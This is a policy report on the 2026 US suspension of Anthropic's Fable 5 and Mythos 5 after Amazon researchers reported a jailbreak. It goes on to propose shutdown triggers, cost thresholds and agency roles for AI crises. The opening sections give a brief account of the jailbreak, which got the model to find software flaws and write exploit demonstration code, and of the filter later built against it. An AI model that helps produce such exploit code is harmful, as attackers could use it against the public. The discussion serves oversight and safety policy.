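Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's scheme for vetted defenders. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

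Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that other companies' frontier models worried him too. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

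At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. As the company understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if this were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything new. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases,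 but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

The government's supporters gave a very different account. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to pull the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the order on the company's response. Lutnick's letter gave another reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

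Later tests mostly support Anthropic's assessment of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also discloses that Fable 5 once wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat them.

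### The terms of restoration

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that their work had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. These partners were roughly 100 vetted American institutions, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

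Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary programmers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work on a common security standard for the industry.

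### Export controls on a hosted model

Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from an AI model.

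It isn't clear that a chatbot exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, but a chatbot user never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. Commerce could respond that a rival can use a model's answers to copy it, so access gives away some of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law plainly covered it. Legion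 LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

### Judgements of the decision

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", with no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, disputed this at a House hearing in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules for such letters didn't require them to.

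Five Democratic senators took a middle position in an August letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers, but thought unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. The shutdown had also taken a tool away from people defending computer networks, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders had signed a letter asking the government to reverse it. On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the finding. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, which is a good reason to have an independent tester with security clearance check their claims before a shutdown.

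The June decision lacked most of the parts of a trigger.

| Part | June 2026 | An illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A jailbreak, with no agreed measure of how bad it was | A jailbreak lets a public model do a dangerous cyber task that no other available model can do |
| Confidence | Evidence given to the company verbally; the two sides disputed its meaning | CAISSI and a second tester both reproduce the result |
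| Decision-maker | The Treasury Secretary took the call, the Commerce Secretary signed the letter | The Commerce Secretary, on CAISSI's written advice |
| Action | A ban on all foreign users, which shut the models down worldwide | Extra filters first, then vetted access if the filters fail |
| Deadline | 90 minutes for the company; no published one for the government | 72 hours to check the claim, 30 days for a full written decision |
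| Ending | Settled in private negotiations | Testers confirm the repair, or the order lapses after 30 days unless renewed in writing |

Members of Congress noticed the same gaps. In a letter on 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, what would persuade him to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether anyone had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

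The times in the illustrative rule come from Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), which proposes responses that get stricter as the threat grows. A narrow jailbreak would lead only to a repair and monitoring, while a moderate increase in misuse risk would lead to narrower access and fuller records. Temporary restrictions would follow if attackers could get around the safeguards on a high-risk capability, and emergency orders would be for acute threats. Maldonado would likewise give the company a confidential warning and a set time to repair its safeguards before any harsher step.

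A plan that ties each level of warning to a response needs a way to decide which level a finding belongs to. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons are right, and much higher if Sacks's description is right. A common scale makes the disagreement easier to test, but a company shouldn't be the only one to score its own product.

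Seventy-two hours is a long time if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Anthropic could have reduced the risk that Friday evening, without shutting anything down, by widening its filters for the weekend to catch anything resembling a search for software flaws. The filters already sent blocked requests to an older model. Programmers would have complained, but hospitals and researchers could have kept using the model for other work.

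According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration finished its framework for frontier models in early August but still hadn't published it in October. Even if the tests have to stay secret, the government can still publish the name of the decision-maker, the right to reply and the conditions for lifting an order. A hospital that relies on a model needs to know how much warning it would get.

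Better technical controls would not fill these gaps. Two members of the House have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*. Anthropic already had that ability in June and used it within hours. Throttling could still be useful, since it gives officials a milder option than shutting a model down.

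### When a restriction is worth its cost

A simple rule helps planners match actions to risks. Let *p* be the probability of an attack if the government does nothing, *L* the loss from that attack, *C* the cost of a restriction and *e* the share of the loss it would avert. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, while acting costs *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

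The government should act when the probability of an attack exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose a restriction costs $500 million and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. The threshold is $500 million divided by $50 billion, or 1%. A government that acted every time the risk was exactly 1% would impose about a hundred restrictions for each attack, and 99 of them would look unnecessary afterwards.

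A cheaper option can raise the level of risk that justifies withdrawing a model. Suppose extra filters cost $50 million and avert 40% of the loss, or $40 billion, so they are worth adding when the risk is above 0.125%. Withdrawing the model costs $450 million more than the filters and averts another $10 billion, so it is better than the filters only when the risk is above 4.5%. At a 2% risk, an official who considered only withdrawal would order it, although the filters would leave the country $250 million better off on average than withdrawal would.

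The share of the loss averted matters just as much. If attackers could easily switch to an equally capable model, the $500 million restriction might avert only 2% of the loss, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 25%. The possibility of switching was central to Anthropic's objection in June. Maldonado wants the government to show that the same capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American one.

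### Why the probabilities are hard to defend

Nobody has a record of past AI-enabled mass attacks from which to calculate *p*. If nothing happens, forecasts of 0.5% and 2% will both look right. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. If the invented costs above applied to restrictions lasting all of that year, that forecaster would add the filters but not withdraw the model. The quarter of forecasters with the lowest estimates would do neither.

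A 1% risk over a year is about 0.05% over 18 days if the risk is spread evenly, so an official who uses the yearly figure to justify an 18-day shutdown overstates the risk twentyfold. The 18-day figure can also mislead, because an attacker might get help from a model in June and use it in December. The relevant probability is the chance that help obtained during those 18 days would lead to an attack at any time.

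Officials can defend an observation more easily than a probability, so planners should calculate in advance how much each warning sign raises the risk of an attack. Suppose they agree on a starting risk of 0.1% and judge that a certain sign is ten times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when it isn't. Seeing the sign raises the risk to about 1%, enough to justify the restriction in the first example. The starting figure is a guess, and if it were 0.01%, the same sign would raise the risk only to about 0.1%. But experts can debate the figure for months in advance, so the official on duty has to establish only whether the sign has appeared.

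### How people game or ignore triggers

A developer that knows which test result will trigger a response can stop testing just before its model reaches it, or describe a worrying result as inconclusive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that after June it may also hesitate to tell the government. Rivals can exploit a trigger too. Rasser observes that the shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. That competitor, Amazon, had a large investment in Anthropic to protect, but the next accuser may gain from a ban. An attacker could also publicise a fake jailbreak to deprive defenders of a useful tool. Independent testing gives some protection against all of these, provided that the testers can choose what to examine and don't have to wait for a report.

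Officials can also ignore a trigger, especially when acting would embarrass their superiors or hurt a popular company. Rosen and Covino propose a council of outside experts, given security clearances in advance, that would meet when an incident crossed a set level of severity. Calling a meeting is easier than ordering a shutdown, so officials have fewer excuses to avoid it. The decision-maker should then have to sign a written decision by the deadline, even if the decision is to do nothing, and send a copy to the relevant committees of Congress. If officials decline to act on the same trigger two or three times, they should rewrite it, because by then companies and other agencies will have stopped taking it seriously.

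## Assigning roles across agencies

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave the Commerce Department only a minor role. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, after the Treasury Secretary took the call that raised the alarm. A company that had used the order to work out which department it would deal with in a crisis would have prepared for the wrong one.

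### How to assign a task

A planner can assign roles in five steps.

1. List the tasks, and make each one narrow. "Biosecurity" is too broad to assign. "Tell DNA suppliers that a new model can help people alter viruses" is about right, because everyone can see whether somebody has done it.
2. Name one lead agency for each task. If there are two, each may assume that the other is acting.
3. Name the supporting agencies, and say what each must provide and how quickly.
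4. Check that the lead agency has the legal power and the staff to do the task.
5. Name the person who settles disputes, and set a deadline for the decision.

Governments most often skip the fourth step, although the staffing arithmetic is simple. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, that becomes about five people, so a two-person desk for urgent warnings needs ten trained staff.

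Suppose the government needs to test whether a new model gives serious help with pathogens. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious lead, with support from the Energy Department's laboratories and the health department. But CAISI has few staff and can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so the planner has to give it more power and people or choose another lead. Somebody must also decide what happens if CAISI considers the model dangerous and the health department doesn't.

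### The two directives of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 covers cybersecurity and the most capable models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed three days later and mainly covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. The table shows the tasks each assigns to the main bodies.

| Body | Executive order | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on nearly every cyber task | Reviews security plans and test methods |
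| White House science adviser | Advises on the tests of models' cyber skills | Shares the lead on a plan for computing power |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws; shares the lead on early access to models | Contributes to a joint security strategy |
| NSA | Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models | Helps companies protect their models from theft and copying |
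| CISA | Speeds up the defence of civilian federal systems; helps states, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools | No task of its own |
| CAISSI | No task of its own; its parent, NIST, advises on tests and early access | None |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | None | Help companies protect their models; apply AI to national security |
| Director of National Intelligence | None | Leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI |
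| Justice Department and FBI | Give priority to prosecuting computer crimes that involve AI | No task of their own |
| Commerce's export-control office | None | None |

Even some of the cyber tasks have no single lead. Under the order, Treasury, NSA and CISA must develop the tests and the early-access framework together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists NSA first for the tests and Treasury first for the framework, but the order doesn't make that distinction. The order's clearest cyber assignment is the decision to designate a model, which belongs to the NSA director alone.

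The order binds agencies but not companies. Just Security points out that the order invokes no existing statute, so the administration couldn't lawfully have used it to require permits for new models. This limits all the agencies in the table that depend on companies' cooperation.

The memorandum does less against misuse than its title suggests. The industry partnerships it orders are meant to give national-security staff access to the most advanced models. It also directs NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the War and Energy departments to help willing companies secure their technology, and sets a deadline of early October. This help may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff and protecting data centres. These are sensible measures against the theft of model weights, but the published text does not make the FBI responsible for receiving reports about dangerous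 customers.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with the failure of an AI system or an attack on one. This excludes attacks that people carry out with AI's help, unless they also damage an AI system. No published section assigns responsibility for incident response, even under this narrow definition. A classified annex due by early September may contain more detail, but a hospital or DNA supplier couldn't read it.

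Formal assignments are a poor guide to who has influence. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an agency-by-agency account from June 2026, notes that Treasury had very little involvement in AI policy six months earlier. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly led much of the order's drafting, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach. The National Security Council, which normally coordinates such work, has no role in the order. A plan that depends on this kind of informal influence can fail when one person leaves.

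### The accord and the task force

The voluntary accord of September 2026 moved some of the work to the companies. Each of the six companies has promised that by 31 December it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

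Officials hope that existing law will make up for the missing penalties. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and others in the administration argue that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. Securities law does encourage honesty, because a company that hides a bad audit from investors may face lawsuits, but it mainly protects people who buy shares. A company that openly told investors its model could help a poisoner might satisfy that law and still release the model.

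The task force that oversees the accord is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Kupor, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. None of the four comes from a health agency. The task force reports to the president and to Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

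Its members have divided some of the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael designs the system for incident reports. Kupor is starting with the views of the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. It may not settle who does what by then. Curi describes rival camps: Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encourage some oversight, while Michael and former AI adviser David Sacks are wary of rules that could slow development or reduce competition. Kupor has suggested that the task force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety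 and security standards.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force has at least asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess AI risk in three areas, one of which is biosecurity and dual-use applications. Sacks co-chairs the council, and its members include Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which signed the accord. The council can call on good scientists, but its report may shape how the government regulates its members' businesses, so health and police officials should review it too.

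### What the cyber focus leaves out

The June order mentions rural hospitals only as places whose computers need protection. It doesn't cover what a hospital should do if a model makes a biological attack easier. The memorandum went to fifteen officials, none of them from the health, agriculture or commerce departments. The order's instruction to prosecutors covers people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Making a biological weapon is already a serious federal crime, but the order doesn't prioritize cases in which someone used AI to help make one.

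NSPM-11 replaced a broader 2024 memorandum, which had required the Energy and Homeland Security departments and CAISI's predecessor to plan classified tests of how much AI models could help with chemical and biological weapons. NSPM-11 calls for standard methods of testing AI for national-security use, but its public text doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons.

Some biological work continues without a clear assignment. CAISSI's existing mandate includes testing models for biological risk. In October 2026, CAISSI and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have secure facilities and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The DNA-screening policy of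 November 2026 assigns specific duties to the health and agriculture departments and NIST.

These bodies lack a connection to one another. Suppose CAISSI finds that a new model helps trained scientists alter a virus. Nobody has a published duty to tell the health department, which may need months to buy medicines, or has to decide whether DNA suppliers should tighten their checks. The agencies would probably work this out by telephone, but they would spend the first days after the warning doing so.

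A single biosecurity plan could assign these steps. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention, detection and response to biological threats as parts of one subject. Governments should handle a warning from an AI company the same way, since one finding may call for tighter DNA screening, extra laboratory tests at hospitals and a police investigation. Horizon expects a breakthrough in AI and biology to involve the offices that have handled past biological incidents. Those offices should learn their roles beforehand.

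Foreign open-weight models are another gap. The Director of National Intelligence has to study foreign AI, and CAISSI has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the early-access framework is voluntary, and a foreign company may publish its model without taking part. The plan should specify who tests such a model in the first week after its release and who passes the results to hospitals and suppliers.

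### CAISSI as the overall lead

An intelligence agency, a White House coordinator, a new regulator or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could take overall charge. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security proposed the centre that is now CAISI for the role. CAISI already tests the leading developers' models and has no power to punish them. Because it is a civilian body, it can also share findings with health agencies, universities and allies more easily than an intelligence agency can.

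The main objection is that CAISSI is weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that a White House office recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Closer contact could help the centre get quick decisions, but it could also make its testers reluctant to call a model dangerous when the president's staff want it released, or to clear one made by a company they dislike.

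Even a much stronger CAISSI couldn't search a suspect's house, order vaccines or run a hospital. Making it answerable for the whole plan would mean blaming it for failures it had no power to prevent. Congress would do better to define each agency's role in law and put CAISSI in charge of evaluating models, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends. The paper argues that the candidates for a single AI lead do fundamentally different jobs.

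### An intelligence agency and secret testing

An intelligence agency could compare a model's abilities with what hostile groups are trying to do. The NSA also has some of the government's best cyber specialists, and can test a model against secret attack methods that a civilian centre may never see. Clayton already chairs the task force, so his office could take over quickly.

Few of the people who need a warning have security clearances, and a foreign health ministry may not trust a classified score. NSA also has a conflict of interest. Its director commands the military's cyber forces, which may want to use a software flaw that a model has found, while defenders want the software's maker to fix it. NSA's skills are also of little use in judging a virology experiment.

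OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models. Companies prefer a tester with no power over them, but the public also has an interest in results that outsiders can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on trust in institutions alone, without verifiable evidence. Secret testing also requires much of this trust, because a developer that fails can't show that the examiners made a mistake.

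Testers have to keep some details secret, because publishing the exact questions that drew dangerous answers about a pathogen would help an attacker. Secret testing can also create risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems makes those systems a target.

The two kinds of testing can be combined. CAISSI could run the evaluation and publish a short conclusion, such as that a model "substantially helps trained scientists with known agents". The NSA would test the most sensitive cyber skills, the Energy Department's laboratories would test the most sensitive weapons questions, and each would give CAISSI a result it could publish. If the secret and open results disagreed, a third team with security clearances would repeat the test.

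NSA's AI Security Center has worked with CAISSI on evaluations. By October, Commerce Department officials were managing the voluntary reviews and had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. NSA still decides which models are covered, so a developer may deal with Commerce about the review and with NSA about whether its model is covered.

### A White House coordinator

A White House official with the president's backing can make agencies act, a power that no agency has over the others. If the health department and CAISSI disagree about a model, this coordinator can settle the matter within a day. The coordinator can also get the budget office to release money, and can bring in the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department without favouring any of them.

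Small staffs and high turnover weaken White House coordination. The National Cyber Director's office has a few dozen people and lost some of its AI staff in 2026. The task force has only 120 days. White House officials are also the most exposed to political pressure, and a coordinator who wanted to protect the industry or punish one company could distort every agency's work at once.

Those weaknesses matter less if the coordinator only settles disputes and checks that others have done their tasks. The homeland security adviser is a natural choice, because the job usually covers terrorism, epidemics and disasters. But the current adviser is also the president's policy chief, so a full-time deputy would have to do the daily work. The deputy should have 24 hours to settle a disagreement about an urgent warning and keep a written record that congressional committees can inspect.

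### A new regulator in the Commerce Department

Three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three provide for evaluations, allow the government to block a dangerous model and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much else the regulator could do.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
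|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | The developer of an advanced model needs approval before releasing it |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

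Companies can refuse to take part in any of the voluntary schemes, and a regulator would fix that. Creating one would also give the government a firmer legal basis for stopping a release than the export-control law that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. Harvard Law Review notes that the department had no easy alternative within the export-control rules. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Commerce rescinded in May 2025.

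The three proposals give the regulator different chances of preventing misuse. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to satisfy the government before release, the only time the government can stop an open-weight model from spreading. It would also delay harmless models, and a small developer may struggle to pay for the process. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators resemble the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024. They might notice a dangerous result halfway through training, but they could also come to share the company's views after years in its offices. The FRONTIER Act would disrupt companies least, but without binding standards a developer may not know what would lead the regulator to block its model.

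None of the three bills is law, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, they would start in January 2029, and developers will have released many new models by then.

Commerce also both promotes American technology abroad and restricts exports, so a regulator there could feel pressure in both directions. Congress would have to keep CAISSI out of decisions on penalties so that companies stay open with its testers. A regulator with these powers would be the best body to restrict a model, but the government would still need a coordinator because the regulator would know little about hospitals or terrorist groups.

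The best arrangement is a White House official who settles disputes between agencies, with a separate lead for each task. IFP wants the White House to set clear agency roles, while the Atlantic Council wants Congress to do it. The president can issue an executive order in weeks, but the next president can cancel it, as happened to the 2023 order on AI. A sensible course would be to assign the roles by order now and ask Congress to make them permanent after agencies have tried them for a year.

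### Staff and money

Several of the lead agencies would struggle to do what the June order asks. CISA has lost roughly a thousand people, about a third of its staff, and was on its third acting director in a row when Horizon reviewed the agencies in June. The order gave it 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand its services and help small hospitals and utilities. CISA can still issue directives quickly, but it needs staff to help thousands of small organisations.

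Treasury leads the clearinghouse but didn't specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget, and the order provides no new funds. Agencies might also be competing for the same few experts, so the plan shouldn't count one virologist as extra help for three agencies at once. The order expands a hiring scheme for cyber specialists, and NSPM-11 creates a reserve of outside AI experts. The reserve would be useful in a crisis if its members already had clearances and knew which agency they would join.

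IFP recommends giving CAISI, the main civilian tester, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and companies directly. That is more than eight times the $10 million maximum that Congress allotted in 2024 to its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. But if better testing prevented even one attack that caused $10 billion in damage, the savings would cover more than a century of the larger budget. This doesn't prove that $84 million is the right figure, but it does show that money is a weak reason for keeping the centre so small.

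White House biosecurity has had the worst staff losses. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022, had about twenty staff under President Biden and almost none by mid-2025. President Trump tried to rebuild the work around one adviser on the National Security Council, the experienced biosecurity official Gerald Parker, but Parker resigned in July 2025, about six months into the effort.

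The law that created the pandemic office lets a president start again without waiting for Congress. Even a staff of ten could keep the list of contacts, follow CAISI's biological findings and make sure the health department, the FBI and DNA suppliers received them. They couldn't replace staff at the health agencies, who would have to act on any warning.

### China's fixed duties

China handles new dangers by adding them to a general emergency law. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public-health emergencies and threats to public security, and most of these have four levels of severity. Local governments usually respond first and pass an emergency to higher authorities if they can't control it.

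Ministries have standing areas of responsibility, so an official who receives a warning doesn't have to work out from scratch which agency should handle it. The National Health Commission deals with epidemics, the Ministry of Emergency Management with natural disasters and industrial accidents, and the police with attacks. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates work on cyber incidents. Reporting times are also fixed, and operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within an hour.

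The American system could use that clarity, but a single incident can fit several categories. If someone used AI to make a virus, the result would be a public-health emergency and a crime, and perhaps also a failure by an AI company. The national plan of February 2025 mentions AI security incidents but doesn't by itself settle which ministry would lead in such a case. A strict hierarchy can also delay warnings, and a duty to report upwards works only if the people who report are safe from punishment. Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about a new disease at the end of 2019.

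### Britain's lead departments

Britain has a simpler arrangement that would suit the United States better. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, publishes a list of emergencies and the department that leads on each. The Home Office leads on terrorism and the health department on epidemics. If the lead department is unclear, the Cabinet Office decides. In a serious crisis, ministers and officials meet in a committee called COBR.

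Testing is separate from these duties. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the technology department and has no power to block a model. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, but it publishes advice and helps ordinary organisations. This suggests that an intelligence agency can do some public work if it has a separate office for it. The AI Security Institute's budget has been about £66 million a year, close to what IFP wants for CAISSI, although the UK has only about a fifth of America's population.

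Britain's institute still depends on American companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. If a company refused, the lead department could prepare hospitals and police but couldn't test the model before release. Britain has a good way of assigning tasks at home but limited control over the source of the risk. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, which has no agreed list of agency roles.

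### A list of leads for the United States

The table fills that gap for work done before an attack. "Law" includes presidential directives, which bind agencies but not companies. "Practice" means that an agency does the work without a clear published duty to do it. "Proposed" means that the assignment is suggested here or in the sources above.

| Task | Lead | Supporters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
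| Decide which models are covered frontier models | NSA director | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, CISA | Law |
| Review new models before release | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury, CISA | Practice; voluntary for companies |
| Test biological and chemical capabilities | CAISSI | Energy Department laboratories; health and agriculture departments | Practice; formal lead proposed |
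| Find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | Law |
| Defend civilian federal systems and help hospitals and utilities | CISA | White House budget office, National Cyber Director | Law |
| Help companies protect model weights | NSA | Director of National Intelligence; War and Energy departments | Law for the joint duty; single lead proposed |
| Track foreign models | Director of National Intelligence | Other intelligence agencies; State Department; CAISSI for tests | Law; CAISSI's part is practice |
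| Receive reports about dangerous capabilities | CAISSI | NSA, CISA, health department | Proposed |
| Receive reports about suspicious users | FBI | AI companies, DNA suppliers | Proposed |
| Oversee DNA screening | Health department | NIST, agriculture department | Law for federal grant-holders, in full from October 2027; overall lead proposed |
| Prepare medicines and hospitals after an AI warning | Health department | CAISSI, FBI, state health agencies | Law for health emergencies; link to AI warnings proposed |
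| Restrict or withdraw a model | Commerce Secretary | CAISSI, National Cyber Director | Practice, on disputed legal authority; new powers proposed |
| Settle disputes between agencies | Full-time deputy to the homeland security adviser | National Cyber Director, White House budget office | Proposed; the task force coordinates until about February 2027 |

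## Responding to an AI-enabled attack

Most of the work after an attack is the same whether or not the attacker used AI. A water company has to restart its pumps, and a hospital has to treat its patients. The United States already has one response plan for cyber incidents and another for disease outbreaks. A third plan for AI attacks would probably slow responders down, because in the first hours they often can't tell whether AI was involved and so wouldn't know which plan to follow. Adding a few AI-specific tasks to the two existing plans makes more sense.

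### The cyber response plan

Federal agencies respond to cyber incidents under President Obama's directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which gives them three jobs to do at the same time.

- Threat response means finding the attacker, collecting evidence and stopping further attacks. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI.
- Asset response means helping the victim repair its systems and warning others with the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads, now through CISA.
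- Intelligence support means working out what is known about the attacker and what may come next. ODNI leads.

A private company that suffers an attack runs its own recovery, and the government normally stays out of the company's decisions about customers, staff and finances.

Investigating an attack can conflict with restoring service. The FBI may want an infected computer left alone for evidence, while the owner wants to wipe it and restart. The directive tells responders to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal, but it doesn't rank them. If an attack has cut off drinking water, investigators should copy what evidence they can in an hour or two, then let the operator restart.

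CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, also from 2016, turns the directive into procedures. In a serious case, agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group made up of the three lead agencies and the agency responsible for the affected industry, such as the Energy Department for electricity or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. Any two of the agencies that regularly work on cyber incidents can ask for a group, so one reluctant department can't block it. The group has no command over its members, which keep control of their own staff.

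Private companies join these groups voluntarily. The 2016 plan makes room for technology firms whose products underpin the internet, and an AI provider could reasonably join on those terms, although the plan wasn't written with chatbots in mind. A proposal in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) would create a firmer arrangement. If the government designated AI as critical infrastructure with CISA as its lead agency, the industry would have a standing federal contact in every group.

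### The severity scale

Officials rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5. The colours come from Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Routine monitoring |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security or the economy | The victim handles it |
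| 2 | Yellow | May affect them | Agencies may use parts of the plan |
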